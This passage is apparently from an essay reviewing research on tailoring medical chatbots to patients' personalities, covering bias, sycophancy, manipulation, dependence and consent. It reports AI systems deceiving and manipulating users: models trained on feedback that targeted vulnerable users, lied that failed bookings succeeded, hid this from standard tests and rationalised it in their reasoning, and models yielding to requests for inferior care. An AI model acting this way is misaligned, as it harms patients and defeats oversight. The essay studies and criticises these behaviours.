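The closest evidence concerns age and sex. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three models on the same neurological symptoms, 30 times for each type of patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended emergency care in 97% of its answers about a 25-year-old man and 7% of those about a 25-year-old woman. The figures were 67% and 7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At age 65 the gap disappeared. The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe for everyone but framed the likely diagnosis differently.

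Age and sex affect which illnesses are likely, so a gap doesn't by itself prove that the advice was wrong. The researchers also used only one set of symptoms. Still, the result shows that a true fact about a patient can lead a model to give very different advice. Telling a model that a patient is high in neuroticism could have the same effect, with much less medical justification.

A model may also react to how a patient sounds, even if it has not been given a label for her. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite medical cases to change the patient's gender or tone. Some rewrites were more emotional or colloquial, and others added hesitant or anxious language. Five models and ten physicians then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of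 the same case.

GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than the physicians (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on the emotional or colloquial rewrites. Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical content, so the researchers also looked at only the cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. The physicians' accuracy barely changed on these, but GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. These are older models, and newer ones may be more consistent. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which used the same three questions, had also found that models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did.

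Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and often did so even more after the rewrites. An anxious patient might therefore get tests she doesn't need. Critics of labelling might expect only the opposite error, such as a doctor with a low opinion of worriers sending her home.

A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, found the more dangerous error, a shift towards less urgent advice. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the test, by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York, the first independent safety evaluation of the product. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions. In some versions, family or friends played down the symptoms, according to the abstract in UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. This made less urgent advice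 much more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7 according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The patient's race and gender had no significant effect, so the large gender gap in the neurological cases may not apply to other products or symptoms.

### A softer style that loses facts

Experiments on warmth suggest a real risk that a reply made gentler will lose a fact, as Ruth's third reply did. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and tested them on tasks where mistakes matter. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and warmth reduced accuracy most when users expressed vulnerability. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to validate a user's false beliefs, according to a summary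 of the work by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026).

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of asking models whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that the idea is a hoax, but a warmer model called coughing "an interesting response".

The experiment did not test tailoring, because its models were warm to everyone. Instructing an ordinary model to be gentle may also do less harm than retraining it to be warm. But a system that was warm only to anxious patients would be warm in the kind of conversation where Ibrahim and colleagues found the most errors.

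Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how an instruction about a model's manner can also change the content of its responses. Without mentioning agreement, they asked Claude Opus to write criteria for grading responses on values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on 20 sets of criteria and on their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposites. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Still, a developer who writes "be supportive with anxious users" could get the same side effect.

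Profiles can also narrow the range of advice a person receives. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* paired 50 invented people with 100 requests for advice, listed the options useful to each person, and checked how many the models offered. Across 13 models, user profiles and stored memories worsened this narrowing by 41.7% on average. The profiles covered characteristics such as age, job, health, mood and preferences, but not Big Five traits.

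### Agreeing with the patient

Sycophancy is the best-studied of the four problems. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an early medical test, which asked models for false information about drugs that have two names. Acetaminophen and Tylenol, for example, are the same medicine, so it makes no sense to ask why one is safer. The models could match such names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 illogical requests, and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B did best, but refused only 21.

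Better instructions helped a lot. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. Training on 300 examples raised GPT-4o-mini's refusals of similar requests about cancer drugs from 12% to 100%. But after training, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama3-8B with only 12. All of these models are now old, and patients rarely ask for something that contradicts itself.

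Patients more often ask for a treatment that is merely worse. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues tested this in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (October 2026), using cases in which people seek advice for someone else: a parent asking about a child, an adult about an elderly parent, or an owner about an animal. A language model wrote 450 cases, 150 of each kind, from clinical guidelines and reference works. Each had a recommended action and a clinically inferior alternative, and a further check removed cases in which the guidance didn't clearly support the difference.

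The researchers kept the medical facts fixed and used 13 versions of the caregiver's messages. In the neutral version, she only asked what to do. In another she asked for the inferior option, and in a third for the recommended one. In the remaining ten, she stressed what was practical, appealed to her values, sought approval, claimed to know the patient best, or expressed fear and guilt. Each of these five approaches appeared both with and without a request for the inferior option.

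GPT-5.6 Luna played the caregiver for up to five exchanges, and GPT-6 Luna judged the advice. The main measure was how often a model gave inappropriate care after answering a neutral question appropriately. Care was inappropriate if the plan put the patient at a meaningful clinical disadvantage.

| Model | Neutral conversation | Manner only | Request for inferior care | Manner and request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
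| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 6.0% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 6.3% | 32.7% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 46.1% | 74.9% | 83.3% |

The caregiver's requests affected the models' failure rates much more than her manner did. Compared with a neutral conversation, asking for inferior care raised the failure rate by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model, while manner alone raised it by only 2.0 to 6.9. When she combined a request with a particular manner, stressing practical difficulties had the largest effect, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate to 65.2%.

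Most of the failures came after the first reply. When caregivers wanted the inferior option, Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 7.1% of cases on its first reply, 42.0% by the second and 70.2% by the fifth. In one conversation it offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby who was spitting up, while still mentioning the medical objections. The judge rated the potential harm as moderate or severe in 78% to 91% of the failures that followed requests for the inferior option.

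The study also covers people who, like Ruth, ask for themselves. In 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers compared requests from the patient with the same requests from her adult child. A preference for inferior care raised failures by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If Ruth says her thighs probably hurt from gardening and she'd rather not bother the doctor, a chatbot may well go along with her.

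The exact rates are uncertain. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations to judge when, if ever, the advice first went wrong. One agreed with the AI judge in 80% of them and the other in 73%. On a matched set, the trainees found that requests for inferior care added 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with the judge's 46.7. The effect is probably real but may be smaller than the table suggests. The simulated caregivers also kept pressing for what they wanted, and many real ones would give up sooner.

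Telling the models to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes helped only partly. When manner and request were combined in the children's cases, failures fell from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts. The update combined several changes, including new training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and better use of memory. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that user memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but says the company has no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, while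 some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. A health company that judges its tailoring by patient satisfaction could miss the same problem.

Later experiments by Jain and colleagues provide some of the evidence that OpenAI lacked. They collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US students, then asked models for advice on personal conflicts with and without this context. Giving a model a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

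The effect also varied widely among the 14 models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the question. Developers can evidently build models that use a profile without agreeing inappropriately, but a company can't assume its chosen model is one of them.

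Memory can also lead to wrong answers on questions of fact. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that read the whole chat history with models that used a memory system, which extracts notes from the history and stores them. The memory systems made models more likely to abandon a correct answer in favour of the user's belief. The extraction step caused much of this effect, possibly because the notes keep what the user believes and drop the discussion around it. An inferred personality profile keeps even less detail about the user, but these experiments did not test one.

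### Why good care may not match the patient

Matching advice to a patient's personality can harm her even when every fact is correct, because what calms her now may keep her anxious in the long run. Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick described this pattern in health anxiety in the 1980s, and their work shaped how cognitive behavioural therapy treats the condition. Reassurance brings quick relief, but the relief fades, a new doubt appears and the patient asks again. She comes to believe that she needs an answer to feel safe, and never finds out that the worry would have passed without one. Therapists therefore help such patients to check less and ask for reassurance less often.

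Medical tests can also be poor at reassuring people. In 2013 Alexandra Rolfe and Christopher Burton pooled 14 trials of diagnostic tests in patients unlikely to have a serious disease, and found that the tests did little to reduce patients' worry.

The first time Ruth asks about her mole, she should get a full answer that includes the changes a doctor ought to see. If her doctor has since examined the mole and found it harmless, and she asks a tenth time, reassuring her again may reinforce the habit. It would be better to ask whether anything has changed and, if not, suggest that she talk to her doctor about the worry itself. The chatbot should choose between these replies by asking about the mole. A system that relied on her neuroticism score might withhold reassurance too early and miss a mole that had changed.

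Avoidance creates a similar problem. A patient who is afraid of needles may feel better if her chatbot stops mentioning her overdue blood test, but exposure therapy, a standard treatment for phobias, would have her face the fear in planned steps. Therapists also often encourage people with depression to resume activities before they feel like it. A chatbot that accommodated either kind of reluctance would work against the treatment.

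A chatbot can avoid these distortions and still be kind, just as a therapist can kindly decline to reassure someone. It should also sometimes adapt what it says first to the patient's current state. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo point out that people under acute stress can absorb little at once, so good crisis support puts listening before information and problem-solving. This is a reason to adapt to a passing state rather than to personality, because it applies as much to calm people who have just had bad news as to worriers.

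### Could tailoring correct a patient's bias?

Supporters can reply that a developer could use a personality profile to counter a patient's usual mistakes rather than to make the system more agreeable. If worriers overestimate rare dangers, the chatbot could tell Ruth how rare muscle damage is and exactly which symptoms matter. If another patient tends to dismiss symptoms, it could put the warning first and ask him what he would do about unexplained pain. Both would get the same facts, but the chatbot would emphasise whatever each was likely to miss.

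There is some evidence of a need that tailoring could meet. In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) had eight models explain to simulated patients how to look after themselves after leaving hospital. Another language model played the patients in 320 cases based on real hospital records. Each patient had one of five personalities: neutral, anxious, distrustful, highly conscientious, or inclined to play down problems. The simulated patients then answered six questions about their care.

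All eight models did worst with distrustful patients and second worst with anxious ones. With GPT-5.5, the best model overall, comprehension was 0.80 for neutral patients and 0.53 for distrustful ones, on a scale where 1 means every answer was correct. GPT-5.5 also covered less of what patients needed to know when the patients were distrustful (0.64) than when they played down problems (0.73). An assistant that uses the same approach with everyone may therefore leave some patients less informed.

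Jang and colleagues did not test a tailored version, so their results don't show that a personality profile would close the gap. They suggest that teach-back might help, in which the clinician asks the patient to explain the plan in her own words and then corrects any misunderstanding. This requires no personality label. The low scores arose mostly because the simulated patients could not restate their own diagnosis, so they may partly reflect how the model portrayed distrust.

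Some faults in medical AI affect users whatever their personality. Fonseca and colleagues had four models support simulated relatives of people newly diagnosed with dementia. The relatives had different personalities and ways of coping, but all four models wrote too much, talked more than they listened, and offered solutions before they understood the situation. Correcting these habits for all users would be simpler than profiling each one.

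### Testing with simulated patients

Simulated patients are useful here because a developer can change one trait and keep the illness the same. *EmoPatient* (2026), a simulator for training doctors in palliative care, has 20 cancer cases and plays each patient as neutral, talkative or distrustful, with the same medical history. In *Patients With Personality*, Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) let the user set six traits on sliders.

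A developer could use similar methods to test Ruth's chatbot for each kind of error separately:

| Possible error | What stays the same | What the developer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A calm patient's messages | Label her "calm" or "high in neuroticism" |
| Stereotype | An anxious patient's messages | Give the correct label or no label |
| Lost facts | The messages and the label | Ask for a gentle tone or leave the tone alone |
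| Agreement | The symptoms and the label | Have the patient ask an open question or say what she hopes to hear |

In every run, the developer would check whether the reply included the warning about muscle pain and how urgently it told her to seek help. Each comparison needs many runs because a model's answers vary. To test understanding as well, the developer would need to have the simulated patient continue the conversation and answer questions afterwards, as in Jang and colleagues' study.

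The few existing tests involving personality traits mostly vary the patient's personality, not whether the model is told about it. In *Reasoning Is Not All You Need*, Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2025) simulated mental health patients with one Big Five trait set high. They found that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did better with agreeable patients. Both models are now old, and the result doesn't show whether telling them the patient's trait would have helped.

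The reliability of such tests depends on the quality of the simulation. Fonseca and colleagues checked theirs by having AI raters that had not seen the assigned profiles infer them from the conversations. For the best simulator, the correlation between inferred and assigned profiles was 0.78. It was still 0.41 when the simulated people had been given no psychological profile, so the raters were inferring part of the profile from details such as age and circumstances.

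Simulated patients can seem realistic without behaving like real ones. Clinicians judged 75% of Schlager and colleagues' simulated conversations realistic, but only 47% of the recorded conversations with real patients. Simulated patients often reveal too much and behave too much alike, according to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026). Even those that withhold information may not disclose more as trust in the doctor grows, which is when a real patient might mention an important symptom.

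A language model playing a neurotic patient may also produce a stereotype of one, and the chatbot under test may have learned the same stereotype from similar text. The chatbot's replies could then suit the simulated patient better than they would suit Ruth. Developers can reduce this risk by repeating the label comparisons with messages from real patients who have agreed to share them and have filled in a personality questionnaire.

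## Manipulation and dependence

Suppose Ruth's chatbot has correctly identified her as a worrier, and its maker wants more patients to take statins. The chatbot could inform her by explaining the likely benefits and side effects and leaving the decision to her. It could persuade her by arguing that her mother's stroke is a reason to take her own risk seriously. Or it could manipulate her by waiting until late evening, when she is most anxious, and asking her to picture her family finding her on the kitchen floor.

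El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, separate manipulation from rational persuasion by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken a person's ability to decide for herself. An appeal to emotion can be rational persuasion or manipulation. Ruth's fear of a stroke reflects something she cares about, so a chatbot can reasonably discuss it. But the scene on the kitchen floor contains no information about how likely a stroke is or how much a statin would help.

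Real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. In one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, a fitness coach gives a client good evidence for exercising more and also shames the client about their body.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be intentional or hidden. One definition that El-Sayed and colleagues quote requires both, but their own definition of manipulative AI output requires neither. Their definition is easier to apply to software, because a chatbot might exploit Ruth's anxiety without anyone having told it to.

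### Does a good goal excuse hidden influence?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish harm done by the process of manipulation from harm done by its outcome. If the chatbot frightens Ruth into taking a statin that prevents a heart attack, the outcome is good, but the chatbot has still bypassed her judgement. Philosophers commonly regard this as a wrong in itself, though one that other considerations can sometimes outweigh.

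The argument that preventing a heart attack justifies hidden influence depends on the system knowing which choice is best for the patient. With statins it often can't know, because the answer depends on how a patient such as Ruth weighs a daily pill and its side effects against a lower risk. A defender could add that doctors also choose their words for effect and that nobody can describe a risk in a perfectly neutral way, but the system would still need to know which choice is best.

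The argument also assumes that the influence has to be hidden to work. In Matz and colleagues' experiment with iPhone adverts, telling people about the tailoring made no detectable difference to its effect. If an open approach works about as well, a good goal can't justify secrecy. A patient who finds out that her health app's messages were meant to frighten her may also ignore its next warning, even one about muscle damage.

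If a man with crushing chest pain wants to wait until morning, a chatbot can simply tell him how dangerous that is. Hidden influence is more tempting in an emergency like this, but the truth is alarming enough without it.

A developer can test a message by asking whether it would still work if the chatbot explained why it sent it. Suppose a chatbot mentions a patient's mother's stroke at bedtime. If it explained that family history affects her risk, she could assess that reason. If it added that it chose bedtime because she scores high in neuroticism, she would probably close the app.

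### How a trait becomes a lever

A persuader who knows someone's personality traits can guess which appeal will work on them. For a person high in neuroticism, the obvious guess is a threat followed by a promise to remove it. Jankovič and colleagues used a similar idea in their app, which stressed danger in its notifications to neurotic users.

Language models can guess which wording will persuade someone with a given personality trait. *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) examines how persuasive messages change when a model's instructions name the reader's Big Five traits. For neuroticism, the most important features were words expressing anxiety and negative emotion. However, no link between a trait and a type of wording held for every model, and no model showed more than 7 of the 15 links the researchers looked for.

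In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models, all of them now old, try to persuade simulated people, some of whom had profiles such as "anxious" or "emotionally sensitive". An AI judge scored each conversation for 15 unethical tactics, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Manipulative emotional appeals scored 1.80 with emotionally sensitive targets and 1.12 with resilient ones. Models that could see a person's weaknesses adapted their tactics to those weaknesses even when the goal was harmless. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted.

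These studies show that models will use personality traits to try to influence people, but this may not affect real people very much. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), AI-written adverts matched to neuroticism did not raise engagement among people high in the trait. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects on people's behaviour, and that some effects were still present a week later. But people's vulnerability depended on the wording and the situation, and was not necessarily a fixed characteristic. A usually calm patient waiting for a biopsy result might therefore be easier to frighten than a usually anxious one on an ordinary day.

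### Targeting that nobody intended

A company could end up with a manipulative chatbot just by training it to please users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how this could happen, using simulated users. In each round of training, the users talked to the model and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made the kinds of reply they liked more common and the kinds they disliked rarer before the next round.

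One setting imitated therapy. The simulated patients wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Most rewarded good advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. The text describing this minority implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others were described in ways that implied independence. Even when the minority made up only 2% of patients, the model learned to recognise them from these cues and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the text didn't say that the minority were gullible.

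Training led the model to treat the two groups differently because doing so got the best ratings, though nobody had instructed it to look for vulnerable people.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Ruth's chatbot could similarly learn to drop her warning about muscle damage. If anxious patients gave better ratings to replies that didn't mention frightening side effects, training could remove the warning for them and keep it for everyone else.

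A company might not notice this harmful behaviour, because the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before the training. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to stop the behaviour. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but it could also make the behaviour subtler. When the task was booking travel, the model trained without filtering learned to lie to users that failed bookings had gone through, while the model trained with filtering learned to talk users out of booking.

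Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer looking only for bad intentions would have found few.

The main weakness of this research is that the users were simulated, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harmful replies. The models were also small and dated from 2024. Companies train on ratings from real users, as OpenAI did for its withdrawn GPT-4o update, but OpenAI did not report that the update had targeted vulnerable users.

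### How much does personalisation add?

The largest study of AI persuasion found that personalisation adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some also used data such as age, gender and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Models that were simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 points in total.

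Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better, adding 2.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A health chatbot could therefore sway Ruth with many medical claims, some of them false, without knowing anything about her personality.

Some smaller studies have found more. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) summarises a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information about its opponent, had 81.7% higher odds than a human debater of increasing the opponent's agreement. If the human succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 65% of the time. Part of this advantage could come from GPT-4's general skill at debating, although it was more persuasive with the information than without it. Eder and colleagues also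 cite a study by Simchon and colleagues in which political adverts matched to people's personalities were slightly more persuasive than ordinary ones.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals tailored to people's demographic group. The tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong group did worst in both, so errors in a profile may partly protect people from manipulation.

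This evidence doesn't show how much a personality profile would add in medicine. Hackenburg and colleagues did not give their models personality scores, and people may hold firmer views on politics than on statins. The evidence on language models is also limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly personalised the messages.

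The closest test in health involved no personality tailoring. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and asked some of them to choose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. These participants then either read one-sided cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal of promoting one of the supplements. The model changed more people's preferences than the cards did when the researchers told it to use tactics such as fear and guilt, but not when it had only the secret goal. Neither version had a clear effect on whether people would give up part of their payment to try the supplement.

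A small average effect is only partly reassuring. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the harm fell on 2% of users and would hardly have changed the average across all users.

### Adapting to signals from the body

A chatbot connected to a watch or headset could respond to a patient's fear as it rises. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment on this kind of hidden adaptation. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or social media. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

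Before they knew, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it used the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without.

The differences are large, but the signals may not have caused them. The model received the signals and the instructions to adapt together, so the instructions alone might have made it more persuasive. It also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements when sensing was on, which could have had the same effect. The study doesn't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly.

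After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Disclosure may have made people more sceptical, but it always came halfway through, so their reactions may have changed by then anyway. The sensing's effect on their opinions did not clearly change. One participant who knew about the sensing still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

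The chatbot was adapting to a passing state, so the experiment provides little evidence about personality. It is still relevant to patients, because some health assistants already connect to fitness trackers. A system that detected Ruth's racing heart could slow down and check that she had understood, or it could use that moment to sell her something.

### Five days with a personalised adviser

Dependence can develop without manipulation. A patient whose doctor doesn't remember her might come to prefer a chatbot that does, then accept its advice without checking it. Akbulut and colleagues' Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice, published in September 2026, is the best test of whether personalisation encourages this.

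The trial randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots. On five consecutive days, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing a set topic, such as personal boundaries or a difficult conversation they needed to have. The control chatbot started afresh each day. The memory-based one received summaries of earlier sessions, and the survey-based one received a summary of the participant's answers to the intake survey. The researchers analysed 992 of the 999 people who completed all five sessions, excluding those who had failed both attention checks.

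The template for that survey summary has places for five psychological measures:

- the Big Five traits
- need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys hard thinking
- the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers concerns such as fairness and loyalty
- the Short Schwartz's Value Survey, which covers values such as security and achievement
- a questionnaire on thriving at work

The intake questions published with the study include only the moral and value questionnaires, so it is unclear how much the chatbot knew about participants' Big Five traits. The chatbot also received facts such as each person's job, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers told it not to speculate beyond what people had stated, so the trial did not test inferred profiles.

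The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between each personalised chatbot and the control. The researchers planned some of these comparisons in advance, and the others were exploratory.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey | Planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot, averaged over five days | 0.03 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 | 0.13 | Yes |
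| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17 | 0.10 | No |
| Willingness to act on advice, first session | −0.35 | −0.41 | No |

None of the planned comparisons in the table found a significant difference. To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked people to list uses for a paperclip and offered them 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Half were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. People who had used the personalised chatbots accepted about as many of the impossible suggestions as the control group. The memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average, but this is weak evidence of over-reliance because accepting a good suggestion is sensible.

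Personalisation at first lowered people's stated willingness to follow advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot which seemed to know too much may have felt intrusive. That can't explain the result for the memory group, because their chatbot had nothing to remember in the first session. But it had the same general instructions to personalise as the survey-based chatbot, and these may have changed its advice. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than the control group's, and by the fifth day the gap had roughly halved.

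The number of personal disclosures also rose faster among people who used the memory-based chatbot than in the control group, yet they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If the result holds up, patients could reveal more to a chatbot with memory without noticing, and so give it more material for a profile.

Time made a clearer difference than personalisation. All three groups felt closer to their chatbot over time and rated it more useful. Afterwards, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. The control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking other people, while the survey group was about as comfortable as before. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of this change the chatbots caused.

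The results may not carry over to patients. The participants were paid volunteers with a median age of 32, and they discussed topics the researchers had chosen. About a quarter reported a disability or long-term health condition, but the participants hadn't come to the chatbot for medical help. Someone who is in pain or waiting for test results may need reassurance more and have fewer people to ask for it. Illness can last for years, and five days is too short to show whether a patient gradually stops calling her doctor.

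The researchers had also removed one possible cause of harm. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they instructed all three versions not to do this. A commercial chatbot might not have such an instruction. The trial was also designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

Akbulut and colleagues describe two other studies relevant to attachment and reliance. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations had no effect on people's social and emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool. Luettgau and colleagues found that after a 20-minute conversation with an AI, people reported following its advice on matters including health. According to the paper's title, following the advice "does not improve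 their well-being".

### Agreement matters more than personality

Matching patients' personalities would be a poor way for a company to win their trust in its chatbot. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing a subject, such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly made the model extraverted or introverted, and had it argue for or against the subject under discussion. They had already measured each participant's extraversion and opinion on the subject.

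People rated the model more highly when it shared their opinion. Matching their extraversion made little difference and, if anything, lowered the ratings slightly. These are the standardised effects of each kind of match, where 0 means no effect:

| Rating of the model | Same opinion | Similar extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Trust | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction | 0.16 | −0.05 |

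Introverts in the study disliked a model that matched their personality. They rated the introverted model lower than extraverts did, perhaps because neither they nor the model kept the conversation going. The study tested only extraversion, one of the Big Five traits, so a match on another trait might work better.

People also misjudged what had influenced them. They found the model more persuasive when it agreed with them, but changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. The model's personality made no difference to how much their opinions changed.

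A chatbot that disagrees with a patient can therefore change her mind, but it may lose some of her trust.

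## Consent, transparency and equal treatment

Ruth might accept the risks of tailoring if she knew about them and thought a more personal chatbot was worth it. To decide, she would need to know:

- that the system has a profile of her personality
- what the profile says, which is that she is high in neuroticism
- what the system based it on, namely a month of messages about sleep, her mother's stroke and a mole
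- what it changed in the advice, which was to remove the warning about muscle damage

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) explain in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that courts have treated information as material if a reasonable patient would find it significant when deciding about a procedure. The missing warning would easily meet that standard.

### Why a general notice is not enough

A general notice might state that a service uses personal information to tailor its answers. That covers the first item on the list, but only vaguely. The company writes the notice before Ruth sends her first message, so it can't include what the system later infers about her. Spector-Bagdady and London call such forms "front-door consent", because patients must accept all the terms or go elsewhere for care. The forms have become so long that patients rarely read or understand them.

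A more specific notice could show Ruth the label, but she would still need to know where it came from. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), researchers gave language models three facts about a user and had them write personalised replies. The models then classified their own claims about the user as stated in the facts, reasonably inferred, stereotyped or fabricated. In Ruth's case, "has asked twice about a mole" is a stated fact, and "is worried about the mole" is a reasonable inference. "Worries a lot, as women her age do" would be a stereotype, and "has an anxiety disorder" would be a fabrication. According to the paper's subtitle, such self-monitoring is misleading, so Ruth shouldn't rely on the chatbot's own account of how it reached the label.

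The last item is the hardest to disclose. A reply with a sentence missing looks complete, and Ruth wouldn't notice that the chatbot had left out muscle damage unless she already knew about it. The company can't tell her exactly what it left out without giving her the warning. She could agree in advance to a general rule, such as not hearing about rare side effects, and some patients would want that. But she would probably want an exception for any side effect that should send her to a doctor.

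Spector-Bagdady and London argue that a patient's consent can't make up for a lack of evidence that an AI tool is safe and works. They contrast a chatbot that screens people for depression, which a patient can decline, with a sepsis alert built into a hospital's records, which a patient usually can't. Both need good evidence first, and asking patients which optional tools they want makes sense only after that. Personality tailoring is optional, since a company could switch it off for one patient, but nobody has shown that it improves health.

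### Finding out why two answers differ

Suppose Ruth's neighbour Alan asks the same chatbot about the same statin and gets the warning she didn't. A reviewer would have to work out whether a clinical fact, a personality trait or chance caused the difference.

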